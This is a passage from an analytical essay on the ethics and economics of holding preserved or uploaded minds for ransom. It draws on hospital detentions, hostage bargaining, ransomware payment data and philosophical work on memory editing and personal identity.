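If the daughter refuses, the engineer suffers most of the harm, while most of the benefit goes to depositors who have not yet been threatened. Every family has a reason to want the others to refuse and to pay when its own turn comes. A restoration directive with the instruction "pay no ransom for me" would be fairer than a rule imposed by someone else, since the engineer would be risking her own revival. The directive should still allow honest bills. If it forbade any payment that an archive made a condition of revival,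 she might stay in storage because nobody was allowed to pay $100,000 for work that really cost $100,000.

### Hospitals that detain patients

Some hospitals hold patients until a legitimate bill is paid. *Hospital Detentions for Non-payment of Fees* (Yates, Brookes and Whitaker, 2017) collected reports from 14 countries, mostly in local newspapers, of more than 950 people whom hospitals had kept after treatment because they couldn't pay. During six weeks in 2016, staff at one facility in the Democratic Republic of the Congo detained 46 of the 85 new mothers who were ready to go home. At another Congolese facility, they detained 16%. In a survey at 13 Kenyan facilities, 52 of 641 women (8.1%) said they had been detained. Extrapolating from a few studies, Yates and colleagues think hospitals detain hundreds of thousands of people a year.

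The hospital usually wants the patient's relatives to pay. This fails when they have abandoned the patient, as sometimes happens to women who become pregnant outside marriage. Some hospitals pay security companies a commission for preventing escapes, and at least one in Nigeria deducted escaped patients' unpaid bills from the salaries of the nurses and doctors responsible for those patients. Human Rights Watch (2015) reported that detained patients in Burundi stopped receiving care and got no food.

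A hospital in Liberia defended detention by saying it treated people other hospitals had turned away. Hospitals also say that few patients would pay if they could avoid the bill by claiming to be poor. An archive that revived the engineer and then wouldn't let her leave could make both arguments. Its costs may be real, and she may be better off than if nobody had revived her, but detaining her is not part of reviving her. Detention would also be easier for the archive than for a hospital, because a detained mother takes up space that another patient needs, while the archive could pause the engineer and hold her for almost nothing.

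Detention also frightens people away from treatment. In a survey at one Kenyan hospital, 53% of uninsured families whose children had cancer gave detention as a reason for abandoning treatment. Depositors' families might similarly refuse revival if they had heard of archives that wouldn't release people.

Governments have found that banning detention isn't enough. Zimbabwe's public hospitals kept detaining mothers despite an official directive. Burundi's president freed detained patients in December 2005 and told a ministry to pay their bills, but the hospitals soon began filling up again. In 2006 he abolished fees for maternity patients and young children. Demand overwhelmed services until the government gave health units money to replace the fees. Over the next five years, deliveries in health units trebled, and infant and child mortality fell by 43%, though other changes may have contributed.

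Human Rights Watch reports that every Valentine's Day the phone company Vodafone pays to free patients in Ghana who are detained over unpaid bills. This helps the patients, but it also shows hospitals that holding people gets bills paid. A charity that paid archives to release revived people would risk the same effect. If it instead paid for revivals in advance, on condition that the archive let people go, the archive would have less excuse for holding anyone.

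### Allegiance as the price of release

A custodian with political aims might want loyalty more than money. During the American Civil War, the Union needed soldiers, and in December 1863 President Lincoln allowed Confederate prisoners to enlist. *Trading Gray for Blue* (Butts, 2005) describes how guards at one camp interviewed each prisoner alone and gave him four choices. He could wait for a prisoner exchange, or he could swear allegiance and then join the Union army, work on public projects in the North, or go home if home was behind Union lines.

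Some of the men who enlisted had always favoured the Union, others wanted pay and protection for their families, and some only wanted to get out of the camp and desert at the first opportunity. Officials couldn't tell them apart by the oath, and the War Department sent the regiments to the western frontier so the men wouldn't have to fight their former comrades, according to the National Archives' *Military Service in the U.S. Volunteer Infantry, "Galvanized Yankees," 1864–1866*.

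This changed the terms for the first regiment, because recruiters had said it would serve on the front lines in the South. In the Dakota Territory, 11% of the men at its main fort died in the first winter. The prisoners who had stayed in the camps went home in the spring of 1865, when the war ended. The War Department turned down the regiment's request to go home too, and the men at the fort served until late November.

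Their loyalty varied. The first regiment fought well at its fort, but more than a tenth of the fourth deserted before reaching its first frontier post, according to Military History Now's *Galvanized Yankees* (2013). The Confederacy also recruited prisoners, and a National Park Service history, also called *Galvanized Yankees*, describes 250 of them at Egypt Station, Mississippi, who threw down their arms when Union troops charged.

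Suppose a political movement ran the engineer's archive and offered to revive her if her daughter swore allegiance to it. Unlike a ransom, which is paid once, allegiance has to continue. If the daughter doesn't believe in the movement, it can rely on her only while it can still harm her mother, so it has a reason never to release her mother completely. It might revive the engineer but keep her on its own machines, where she could still write cheerful letters to her family.

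### An archive that holds a population

An archive might hold the people of a whole city or country, like the uploaded refugees in *Eclipse Phase*, and bargain with their government. Governments seem to be poor at bargaining for hostages. Shortland says they have no obvious budget limit, often hurry to settle, and have no international system to stop one government's generosity from raising the price for the next. Jenkins describes hijackers who demanded in 1985 that Israel release more than 700 prisoners. Israel released some during the negotiations, calling that release unrelated, and 700 more after the last hostages were free.

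The archive needn't trade everyone at once. While the United States was selling arms to Iran, captors in Lebanon freed hostages one at a time and took new ones to bargain with later. An archive with a million people could revive them in groups of a thousand and demand a new concession before each group. These concessions could include things only a government can give, such as immunity from prosecution or a ban on rival archives. After enough of these bargains, it would be hard to tell whether the elected government or the archive was running the country.

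A government would find it very difficult to keep a promise to abandon a million citizens whose relatives can vote. It might also gain less by keeping that promise than it would in an ordinary hostage-taking, where refusal is usually justified as a way to protect future hostages. If one archive already holds almost everybody, there are few others to protect, and refusal would mainly stop the same archive from making another demand.

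Such an archive might not need to make threats. Jenkins notes that terrorists sometimes use hostages as shields against military action. A government would similarly hesitate to raid a building that held the only copies of a million people, or to let the archive's owner go bankrupt. The owner could then take large financial risks and expect a government rescue.

### A captive who may be someone else

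In Greg Egan's short story "A Kidnapping", published in his 1995 collection *Axiomatic*, hackers contact a man and tell him they have a digital copy of his wife. His wife is safe and has never had her brain scanned. The hackers built the copy from his memories of her, using a scan of his brain. His wife doesn't want him to pay the ransom, and tears up a self-portrait to show him that damaging an image of her doesn't hurt her.

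The man would have trouble detecting the substitution by asking questions, because he can check only answers he already knows, and a captive made from his memories could give those. The engineer's daughter would have the same difficulty if the archive had lost the real file and built a convincing imitation from her recollections. She would do better to ask something she didn't know but could check, such as where her mother had hidden a key.

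The captive may be a person even if she isn't his wife. The self-portrait shows that his wife feels nothing when the hackers hurt the copy, but it doesn't show that the copy feels nothing. If the copy can suffer, torturing her is wrong whatever her origins, and he has a reason to help her even without the special duty that marriage might give him to his wife. His wife can decide what happens to her own likeness, but she has no authority to dismiss another person's pain.

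It doesn't follow that he should pay. Ordinary kidnappers have to find and seize each victim, while these hackers can make victims from memories whenever they want money. If people reliably paid to stop any simulated person from suffering, they would be paying criminals to create more. The case for refusing is stronger here than in most kidnappings, even if the captive is conscious. The case for paying is strongest if he can be confident that the torture will stop, but he can't monitor the hackers' machines.

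In the story, the husband pays on condition that the hackers halt the simulation and hand it over to him after his death, because he has arranged to live on as an upload and doesn't want to spend eternity without his wife. Asking them to halt it is sensible, since that would end the captive's suffering if she has any. The handover is harder to defend, because he is arranging for someone who may not be his wife to wake up as his companion without anyone having asked her.

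## Ransomware and the copy that is never given back

The hackers in Egan's story could have taken the husband's money and left a second copy of the simulation running, and he would have had no way to find out. Companies that pay to recover data from ransomware, malicious software that criminals use to hold data hostage, also can't confirm that no copy remains. Ransomware attacks are probably the closest existing crime to holding a stored mind for ransom, since both involve a captured file. So far the files have been records, not people, so any conclusion about the engineer is an inference.

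### Locking data and leaking it

In the basic attack, criminals break into a network and run a program that encrypts the files there, scrambling them so that only someone with the right key can read them. Then they offer to sell that key. The method uses one key to lock the files and another to unlock them. The program contains only the locking key, so a victim can't recover the files by taking the program apart.

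Young and Yung (1996), in *Cryptovirology*, described extortion by encryption when people mostly thought of cryptography as a defence. They warned that attackers could use it to cut people off from their information and to break its confidentiality. Criminals later combined the two by copying the data before encrypting it and threatening to publish the copy if the victim doesn't pay. Some now skip the encryption and only threaten to publish.

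A thief who encrypted the archive's only copy of the engineer would become her custodian, because the archive would still have its disks but couldn't run her. If he instead copied her file and left the original alone, he would have a different kind of power, because both he and the archive could run her.

For a stored mind, the two threats partly work against each other. If the thief published a readable copy of the engineer, he could no longer charge for the key. Her daughter could download the copy and restore her, though anyone else could run her too.

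### Who pays, and what they get back

Criminals don't report their income, so ransomware figures come from companies that each see part of the market, and several of them sell protection against ransomware. Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, published some of the newest figures in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, 15% of its clients paid when attackers had only stolen data. The payment rate for all clients was also a record low, though Coveware doesn't give the number.

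Veeam, the backup company that owns Coveware, covers a longer period in *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*. Coveware's clients paid in about 77% of cases in 2019, 30% in 2024 and 24% in 2025. These clients hired specialists, so they may be less likely to pay than victims who face a gang alone.

Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, estimates that 28% of victims paid in 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. That is close to Coveware's figure, but Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's rate for 2024 as 63.8%, more than double Coveware's. It's hard to believe that the rate fell that much worldwide in a year when it changed by six percentage points among Coveware's clients. Chainalysis warns in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks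 Escalate* that gangs sometimes post false claims or repost old victims, which would inflate the number of victims and make the share who pay look too small.

Total ransom payments may not have fallen in 2025. Chainalysis counted about $820 million for the year, 8% less than the $892 million for 2024, but its first estimate for 2024 was only $813 million. It expects the 2025 total to grow towards $900 million as it identifies more of the gangs' accounts.

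In *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey that a research firm carried out for the security company Sophos, 48% of organisations whose data attackers had encrypted paid the ransom. This seems to contradict the low payment rates, but much of the gap may come from who is counted. Ransomware had hit all 2,158 organisations surveyed, but attackers encrypted data at only 1,214 of them. If none of the others paid, about 27% of all the organisations did. The survey also leaves out very small firms, since the respondents were IT and security leaders at organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees.

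It is harder to find out how much data victims recovered by paying. Sophos counts victims as having paid if they chose the answer "we paid ransom and got data back", so those who paid and got nothing had no obvious answer to choose. Only 2% of organisations with encrypted data recovered none of it by any means. Veeam reports that 10% of organisations that paid recovered more than 90% of their data, and that most recovered less than half. Veeam has a commercial reason to make paying look bad, but its figures and the 2% figure could both be true if most victims get something back and few get everything.

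Losing part of the data would matter more for a mind than for a company. A firm can carry on with 60% of its invoices, but an archive with 60% of the engineer's file might not be able to run her, or might have to fill the gaps with guesses. However, Veeam blames some of the losses on files that were in use during the attack, and a stored mind would not be in use. If the key was genuine, her daughter might therefore recover a larger share of the data than the average company does.

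### When paying is worth it

Suppose that a victim values the data at *V*, thinks that paying *P* will recover it with probability *q*, and has no other way to get it back. On average she gains by paying only if

*qV* > *P*.

Suppose the daughter values her mother's restoration at $1 million and thinks there is a 60% chance that the thief will send a working key. She should pay up to $600,000. If he asks for $400,000, she gains $200,000 on average by paying. If she thought the chance of recovering the whole file was 10%, she should pay at most $100,000.

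Suppose she pays the $400,000, and the thief demands another $500,000 instead of sending the key. The first payment is gone whatever she does. If she still believes in the 60% chance, by the same test she should pay again, since $600,000 is more than $500,000. She would then have spent $900,000 on a chance she valued at $600,000.

But the thief has just broken his word, so she should trust him less. If *q* falls to 40%, the most she should pay is $400,000, so she should refuse the $500,000 demand. It would have been better to consider the risk of a second demand before paying anything. If she had put that risk at 50% and meant to pay, her average total cost would have been $400,000 + 0.5 × $500,000 = $650,000, which is too much. In Sophos' survey, 18% of the organisations that disclosed both figures paid more than the attackers first asked for, though it isn't clear how many of them had faced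 a second demand.

Whether a ransom is worth paying also depends on who is deciding. If criminals encrypted an archive's files, the archive might negotiate with them itself, and it might value the engineer's file at only the $50,000 it expected to lose in a lawsuit. It would then refuse a demand for $100,000 that her daughter would gladly have paid. The criminals could go to the daughter directly. Veeam calls the equivalent tactic against companies "drag-along extortion", in which attackers contact the victim's clients, some of whom have helped to pay the ransom.

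### Why nobody can buy back a copy

The daughter can check a key by using it, but she can't check whether the thief has kept a promise to delete a stolen copy. Even if he showed her an empty disk or let her watch him erase the file, he could still have copies on other disks or have already sent it to other people.

A gang's concern for its reputation doesn't do much to make it delete stolen data either. Victims talk to each other and to negotiators, so a gang that hopes for more ransoms has a reason to send keys that work, but victims can't tell whether it has deleted their data. LockBit, which attacked about 7,000 victims in two years, seems to have behaved accordingly. After police disrupted it in February 2024, investigators found that it had not intentionally deleted any stolen data since 2022, despite repeated payments. Coveware concedes that many professionals had advised victims to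 pay LockBit because they thought it had a strong financial incentive to keep its promises.

Even a thief who wants to keep a promise to delete stolen data might not be able to, because someone else may have a copy. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records from many clients of the software company Klue. Somebody reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a separate criminal group then turned out to have samples of the same data.

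A thief who sends the engineer's file to her daughter can still keep a copy. The daughter can restore her mother, but the thief can start his own copy whenever he likes. That copy would wake up as much a captive as if nobody had paid, with no memory of a rescue, because the rescue would have happened to someone else. A kidnapper who releases his hostage, by contrast, no longer has her. Her family can see that she is home, and he would have to catch her again before he could make another demand.

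The thief could also use the retained copy against the woman who went free. The thief could question it about her passwords, or test approaches on it before trying them on her. The copy would become less useful for this as she changed. A threat to hurt the copy would remain effective much longer, because an old copy can suffer as much as a recent one.

After the first payment, then, the thief would be charging only for not misusing the copy, and he could charge again every year. If the daughter agreed to pay $20,000 a year indefinitely, the payments would be worth $400,000 to him at 5% interest, as much as the original ransom. She would also be an easy target for people who had no copy. Veeam mentions an FBI warning about scammers who wrote to executives in the name of a known ransomware gang, and someone could just as easily offer to delete a copy of an engineer that he had never stolen.

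An unscanned preserved brain is an exception. Returning it intact would be much more like releasing a captive, because current methods of scanning a brain in synaptic detail destroy it.

Companies seem to have learned not to pay gangs to delete stolen data. Veeam tracked several mass data thefts by one gang, CL0P. Close to 20% of victims paid in one 2023 campaign, only about 2.5% paid in another months later, and by 2024 nobody paid. But victims with very sensitive data still pay. In the second quarter of 2026, Coveware saw law firms pay large sums to a group that threatened to expose their clients' legal records.

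The engineer's daughter would be more like the law firms than like CL0P's later victims. Families might keep paying for promises that most companies have stopped believing, because nobody can be expected to put up with the torture of a parent as a company puts up with the embarrassment of telling its customers about a leak.

### Banning payment

A payment ban is a refusal policy that the law imposes on victims, in the hope that criminals will stop attacking people who can't pay. The British government opened a consultation on one in January 2025. Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* reports that 72% of respondents supported a ban for public bodies and critical infrastructure, and 60% thought it would deter attacks on them. In July 2025 the government confirmed that it would go ahead, but the ban was missing from the 2026 King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws.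 Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might* suggested that the ban had lost momentum.

The government revived its plan to ban ransomware payments on 3 December 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) announced a ban covering the public sector, including hospitals, schools and councils, and critical infrastructure such as power stations. The ban is not yet law, but the government intends to include it in the National Security Bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the announcement gave no timetable and did not explain how the ban would be enforced. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that the ban would also apply when attackers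 have only stolen data, and that organisations that break it would face sanctions, including fines.

Private firms could still pay. Martin (2026) explains in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that medium and large organisations would have to report an attack within 72 hours, but would disclose a payment only after making it. The announcement didn't mention an earlier plan to make victims notify officials before paying, which would have let the government block some payments.

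The ban probably wouldn't deter many attacks. The government won't publish a full list of the infrastructure companies covered by the ban, so a gang may not know that its victim is forbidden to pay. Help Net Security also describes a 2025 workshop at RUSI, a defence think tank, where some of the 38 participants pointed out that most attackers take whatever opportunity they find, and that British victims are probably less than a tenth of the world total. There is little experience to settle the matter. TechRound mentions similar laws in North Carolina and Florida, but not much data on their results.

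A ban like the British one wouldn't stop the engineer's daughter from paying, but it could stop a public archive. A hospital that can't pay may go through terrible weeks before it can rebuild its systems. The consequences for an archive might be worse, because it can't rebuild the engineer if criminals have encrypted her only copy.

A ban on paying for deletion would be easier to defend, because the payer can't tell whether the copy was deleted. A law could forbid those payments and still let people buy the key to a mind's only copy, but this exception would give criminals a reason to destroy the other copies first.

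### Backups

A second copy in another archive protects the engineer against encryption much better than a ban would. If that copy works, her daughter doesn't need the thief's key. Suppose her daughter has to answer the thief before she can test the copy, and thinks it is 90% likely to work. Paying would then make a difference only in the remaining 10% of cases, so the most she should pay falls from $600,000 to $60,000.

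Backups already do this for companies. In Sophos' survey, 66% of organisations with encrypted data used backups to recover. Since 48% paid and 2% recovered nothing, at least 16% must have both paid and used backups, perhaps because their backups were incomplete. According to Veeam, two-thirds of decisions to pay resulted from backups that failed when the victim needed them. Some attackers cause this failure by quietly changing the backup settings and waiting for the good copies to expire before encrypting the data.

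That trick would be more dangerous to a running upload than to the engineer, because the upload's archive regularly replaces old checkpoints with new ones. She has been dead for forty years, so an old copy of her is as good as a new one and nobody needs to overwrite it. But her backups would be harder to test. Veeam warns that "a backup you have never restored from is just a hypothesis," and restoring from hers would mean waking her up.

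Backups don't protect her against theft, and each one is another place to steal her from. Suppose that over a century each copy has an independent 10% chance of being lost, as with the three archives considered earlier, and an independent 2% chance of being stolen. With *n* copies, the chance of losing all of them is 0.1<sup>*n*</sup>, and the chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>.

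| Copies | Chance of losing every copy | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 9.6% |

The right number of copies depends on how bad theft would be compared with total loss, meaning never being restored. A second copy cuts the risk of total loss by 9 percentage points and adds about 2 points to the risk of theft, so it is worth having unless theft would be more than about 4.6 times as bad as total loss. A third cuts the risk of total loss by only 0.9 points and adds 1.9 points to the risk of theft, so it is worth having only if theft would be less than about half as bad. A depositor who feared that Hanson's pirates would torture millions of copies of her might well think theft was much worse than total loss. If she thought it was more than 45 times as bad, then on these numbers even one copy would not be worth having.

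The probabilities are invented, and real ones wouldn't be independent. One flaw in software that every archive used could expose all the copies at once, in which case a third copy would add less to the risk of theft. The table also doesn't account for replacing lost copies. If the archives checked on each other and made a new copy whenever one failed, keeping two or three could be far safer against loss than the table shows. The archives can't repair a theft this way, because they can't take back what a thief has copied and may never learn that it was stolen.

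This favours a few well-guarded copies over many scattered ones. Encrypting each copy and splitting the key among several people would make a stolen file useless on its own, but losing too many pieces of the key would make the file permanently unreadable.

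## Editing a mind before running it

A custodian with a readable copy of the engineer, unlike a thief with an encrypted one, can run her. If he understands the file well enough, he can also change her first. Editing a mind may be much harder than running one. Someone could copy a brain's workings without knowing which synapses hold a particular memory, just as a clerk can photocopy a letter in a language he can't read. So the first custodians who can restore people might have little ability to edit them.

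### What a custodian could change

| Change | What the archive might do | How the engineer would wake up |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a memory | Remove the lawsuit she brought against the archive | Trusting a company she had good reason to distrust |
| Inserting a false memory | Add an afternoon on which she signed a ten-year contract | Feeling bound by a promise she never made |
| Changing a disposition | Make her more loyal or quicker to obey | Disliking the work, perhaps, but unable to refuse it |
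| Changing a preference | Make her love the work for its own sake | Eager to accept the archive's terms |
| Choosing an older checkpoint | Run her as she was at forty instead of sixty | Exactly as she was at forty, before the lawsuit |

Deleting one memory cleanly would be hard because memories refer to each other. If the archive deleted only the memory of the lawsuit, the engineer might still remember paying a lawyer and dreading his letters. The archive would have to delete those memories too or invent another reason for them, so deleting a memory would often require adding a false one.

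A false memory can change what she does without changing her values. Suppose she falsely remembers the archive's director sitting beside her while she was dying. She would sensibly feel grateful, and might work hard for the archive because of it. This is closer to lying to her than to brainwashing her, except that she can't catch the lie by remembering what really happened.

The most useful false memory for a custodian would be a memory of agreeing to his terms. Kara.Reviews' *Review of Glasshouse*, about Charles Stross's 2006 novel, asks whether your lack of consent would matter if somebody had edited your memory so that you remembered consenting. It would still matter, because consent is something a person does, and her memory is only evidence that she did it. Similarly, a forged signature doesn't bind a woman to a contract, even if it fools her.

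Editing an engineer's disposition might produce the same work as editing her preferences, but she would explain herself differently if questioned. An engineer edited for loyalty might say that she would rather be building bridges but could never let the archive down. An engineer with edited preferences would say that she had the job she always wanted, which would make it harder to recognise her as a victim.

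### Choosing an older checkpoint

Running an older checkpoint changes no data, so a test for file tampering would not detect it. It also leaves no related memories that hint at what is missing. If the engineer spent her fifties fighting the archive, her checkpoint from age forty has no memory of the lawsuit, the lawyer's letters or anything she learned from the fight about how the archive treats people.

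The archive would also lose twenty years of her skills, which might be why it wanted her. With yearly checkpoints, it could pick the last one before the quarrel and lose much less. Frequent checkpoints protect a depositor against accidents, but they also let a custodian choose more precisely what the restored depositor knows.

The narrator of *Glasshouse*, Robin, wakes up in an unfamiliar body, in a closed society where he has no civil rights, and can't remember agreeing to any of it. According to a review in the magazine Strange Horizons, he first suspects that someone tampered with his backup, then concludes that he *is* the backup, made before a later version of him consented, and that the consent still binds him. The review compares this to a fifty-year-old imposing a decision on their thirty-year-old self, whereas with an ordinary promise the older person keeps a commitment the younger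 one made.

An archive could do the same to the engineer by running her from age forty and showing her a genuine contract that she signed at sixty. She would be working under terms accepted by a woman with twenty more years of experience, whose reasons for signing she may not share.

### Why editing can replace bargaining

A custodian who bargains with the engineer can only get terms she will accept. He might learn from trial runs that she would serve at most eight years. If he wants thirty, he still has to offer her more, threaten her or settle for eight. But if he can edit her preferences, he can make her willing to serve thirty.

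He might manage this without understanding much about her mind. He could make a small change to a copy, run it, ask the question, and keep the change if the answer was more favourable. Breeders made dogs tamer in roughly this way long before anyone knew about genes. If a change raised her chance of agreeing from 5% to 50%, he would need an average of two runs to get her agreement instead of twenty.

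The edit would also affect what she did after agreeing. An unedited run that finally said yes might regret it by the evening, but an engineer whose preferences he had edited would go on wanting to work. Caplan expects employers to want docile workers, and with editing they wouldn't have to find docile people to copy.

Editing could also produce the real loyalty that Confederate prisoners' oaths couldn't guarantee. A political movement that edited the engineer could let her go home instead of keeping her on its own machines, and she would campaign for it there without being coerced.

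Editing a file can't directly give a custodian everything it wants. Editing the engineer wouldn't change her daughter's mind about the archive, although hearing her mother sincerely praise it might. Editing could also make the engineer worse at her job, if the trait removed to stop her arguing with the archive also makes her argue with bad designs. The archive could test for this with more trial runs, but it might not notice the damage until one of her bridges collapsed.

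### Censorship in *Glasshouse*

In the backstory of Stross's novel, a whole civilisation is edited. People use machines called assembler gates to heal injuries, change bodies, make backups and travel. A gate takes a person apart, records them and rebuilds them from the record. Every trip is therefore a kind of restoration, and whoever controls the gate's software can edit the traveller.

In the novel's "censorship wars", factions use self-copying programs to delete historical records and people's memories of why the wars began. The worst program, Curious Yellow, removes memories, especially of earlier history, from anyone who uses an infected gate. It also leaves a copy of itself in the victim, who then feels compelled to enter the commands that infect any clean gate they reach.

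The people who run the gates might not know about any of this. Similarly, if an archive's software were compromised, it might edit every depositor it restored, even if the staff were honest and never intended any edits.

Making the same edit to many people would also make it harder to discover. If an archive deleted only the engineer's memory of the lawsuit, her daughter could tell her about it. If it deleted a scandal from the memories of a hundred thousand depositors, they would confirm each other's mistakes, and the few people who remembered the scandal might sound like cranks. The novel is fiction and can't show that anyone could build such a program, but the social effect requires only that nearly everybody depends on the same restoration software.

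### Repair and alteration

A custodian may have to change a damaged mind to revive it at all. *Revival of Alcor Patients* (Merkle, 2018) describes three ways in which the cryonics organisation Alcor might revive the people it stores. The first, "in situ repair", would send microscopic robots through the blood vessels to mend the frozen tissue. The second, "molecular scan-and-restore", would record the position and type of every atom, correct the damage in the recording with software, and use the corrected recording to rebuild or repair the brain. The third would turn the corrected recording into an emulation.

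The software's corrections would be an obvious place to hide an edit. Merkle expects the brain's redundancy to allow accurate reconstruction up to some level of damage, beyond which the data becomes ambiguous. What is left of the engineer would then fit several slightly different people, and somebody would have to choose between them.

Suppose first that the archive only fills gaps. Merkle expects some patients to wake up healthy but with some amnesia, and suggests filling in common knowledge, such as how to speak a common language. If the engineer spoke English, restoring it seems to be repair, even if the scan no longer contained it. But an archive might also count it as common knowledge that people pay for their revival with labour. Filling a gap in a suspicious woman's temperament with the average of other people's could also make her more trusting.

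A natural test is whether a change makes the file more like the person who went into storage. Merkle proposes a way to measure this likeness when testing revival methods on volunteers. Researchers would build one emulation from recordings of a volunteer's nerve impulses before death and another from a scan of the preserved brain. They would compare the two without running the scan-based one, subtract the percentage difference from 100, and call the result the "revival fidelity".

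Nobody recorded the engineer's nerve impulses, so the archive couldn't calculate a fidelity score for her. Even if it could, the score would be a poor measure of deliberate edits. If her grudge against the archive took up one ten-thousandth of the data, the archive could delete it and still report a fidelity of 99.99%.

Next, suppose the engineer had asked the archive to remove her memory of a terrible car crash. Removing it would make the restored woman less like the depositor, but it seems acceptable because she asked for it, so permission matters more here than resemblance. Her permission covers only what she asked for, and it may be out of date. If she made the request at forty-five but was giving talks about the crash at sixty, the archive should assume she wanted to keep the memory, unless her restoration directive made clear that she didn't.

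If the archive's own driver had caused the crash, the deletion that relieved her pain would also remove a witness. Publishers Weekly's review of the novel *Glasshouse* describes people wiping wartime memories that are too painful or "too dangerously inconvenient for someone else". A memory can be both, so in a case like this somebody with no stake in the crash should carry out her request and keep a copy of the original file.

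Finally, suppose the archive removes the engineer's hostility towards it. She never asked for this, and her hostility isn't damage, so it looks like alteration. The case is harder if she developed dementia in her last months and came to believe that the archive's staff were poisoning her. The archive could reasonably repair this by correcting the delusion or by running a checkpoint from before she fell ill.

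One test of the archive's motives is how it treats delusions that benefit it. Suppose the same disease made another depositor so trusting that he gave the archive everything he owned. The archive could plausibly claim to be practising medicine if it restored his good sense and returned his money, but it would be using medicine as an excuse if it corrected only the delusions that harmed its interests.

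### When the edited mind is still the depositor

In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines a conscious robot named Shriya who has a backup made every year. She dies in a parachuting accident, and a week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a five-month-old backup. To her it feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke up in August. She will have to retake her knitting course, but otherwise she seems to have lost little more than a video-game character does when it returns to a save point.

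Schwitzgebel then imagines an older backup. If the backup were ten years old, Shriya would lose much more. If it dated from when she was five, the accident would be much more like an ordinary death, because the new Shriya would probably grow into a very different person. He reasons similarly that small flaws in the backup don't matter, since people change a little from day to day, but after huge changes the new robot would merely resemble Shriya. He concludes that being the same person would become a matter of degree.

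The philosopher Derek Parfit had reached a similar view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He thought what matters in survival is how someone's mind is linked to a later one. Some links are direct, as when a person remembers an experience or carries out an earlier intention. Parfit called two minds strongly linked if they had at least half as many direct links as a person's mind normally has from one day to the next. Two minds can also be linked indirectly, through a chain of minds each strongly linked to the next.

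Parfit imagined a range of operations that would turn him, step by step, into a replica of Greta Garbo. It is hard to believe that one step would kill him when the step before it had not. He thought that someone could know everything about a result in the middle of the range and still have no answer to the question of whether it was him.

A custodian could exploit this by making many small edits. Suppose each edit removes 1% of the remaining direct links between the engineer and the depositor. After 69 edits, slightly less than half would be left. Yet each version would have strong links to the one before, so an unbroken chain would connect the final version to the depositor. People also change greatly over a lifetime, but they live through the changes and can sometimes resist them.

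Counting links also ignores which ones the custodian removes. In experiments published in 2014, the psychologists Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found that people thought a change in moral character would alter who someone is more than memory loss would. The experiments measured only beliefs about identity, but if those beliefs are right, editing the engineer's loyalties could do more to replace her than deleting five months of her memories.

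Schwitzgebel also asks whether the new Shriya must keep a promise the original made in July, after the backup, to give some lectures in China. He thinks perhaps she should if the backup is five months old, maybe not if it is five years old, and presumably not if it is a child.

He is less sure about crimes. Shriya could argue that if someone had installed her March backup in a second body in March, nobody would blame the second Shriya for what the first did in July, and that her own case differs only because the backup was installed later. In a comment below the essay, a reader objects that people could then commit crimes and escape punishment by switching to an older backup.

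Debtors could do that too, so releasing every older checkpoint from later promises would be a mistake. A fairer rule would depend on who chose the checkpoint. If the engineer arranged to be restored from age forty to escape a debt, she should still owe it. If the archive chose age forty because that version knew nothing about the archive's conduct, it shouldn't also be able to enforce what she signed at sixty.

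### Who is wronged

A custodian might find the uncertainty about identity convenient. When the daughter complains that he has altered her mother, he can say that this is a new person with some of her mother's memories. He can also dismiss the edited engineer's complaint about her contract by saying that she signed it. He can't consistently give both answers, and he wrongs somebody whether or not editing creates a new person.

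If the edited mind is still the depositor, the custodian has changed her without permission for his own benefit. A surgeon who did this to a patient under anaesthetic would have wronged her badly, even if she woke up pleased with the result. The edit doesn't hurt the depositor while the custodian is making it, because, as Merkle points out, a stored emulation is only data and can't feel pain, but it determines what will happen to her when she wakes.

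A custodian who secretly edits the engineer's only file might wrong her even if nobody ever runs it. Schwitzgebel thinks that secretly deleting Shriya's backup would wrong her by putting her at risk, even if she never needed it. The edit puts the engineer at a similar risk.

If the edited mind is somebody else, the custodian hasn't restored the depositor. An archive that took her money to revive her still owes her a revival, and if it overwrote her only file, it has destroyed her. A finder who had no duty to revive her and kept the original file has done her a smaller wrong by using her private memories after her death to make someone else.

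The finder may have done a greater wrong to the new woman, because he gave her desires that suited him. He could reply that she has nothing to complain about, since she would never have existed without the edit. Parfit called this general difficulty the non-identity problem. Gregory Kavka discussed it in 1982 with the example of a couple who conceive a child only because a rich man has paid them for a slave. The child would not otherwise have existed and may have a life worth living, so the finder's defence would excuse the couple too, but they have still treated the child terribly.

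If identity is a matter of degree, larger edits may wrong the depositor less but the new woman more. There is no obvious amount of editing at which the custodian wrongs neither of them.

Merkle thinks it would be unethical to revive a volunteer just to test a revival method, because the person who woke up might be someone different who had never consented. But he also thinks Alcor should eventually revive its patients, even if the best available method has a fidelity well below 100%. These positions are compatible because reviving a patient, unlike a test revival, is an attempt to save that patient. A custodian who edits someone for profit also risks creating a different person, but can't justify the risk as a rescue attempt.

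### If the edited mind approves

Suppose an investigator finds the edited engineer at work, tells her exactly what the archive did, and offers to take her somewhere else. She thanks him and says that she loves her job. The archive could then defend itself like this:

1. The engineer wants to do this work, even after learning why she wants to.
2. Her desires are as much her own as anyone else's, since nobody chooses the influences that first shaped them.
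3. Work that an informed person truly wants to do doesn't wrong her.
4. It doesn't wrong anyone else either.
5. The archive may therefore have her do it.

The first premise may be true, but her approval is very weak evidence that the work is good for her. The archive could also have edited how she would react to hearing about the edit. If she would say yes whether her life was good or bad, the investigator can't learn from her answer which it is.

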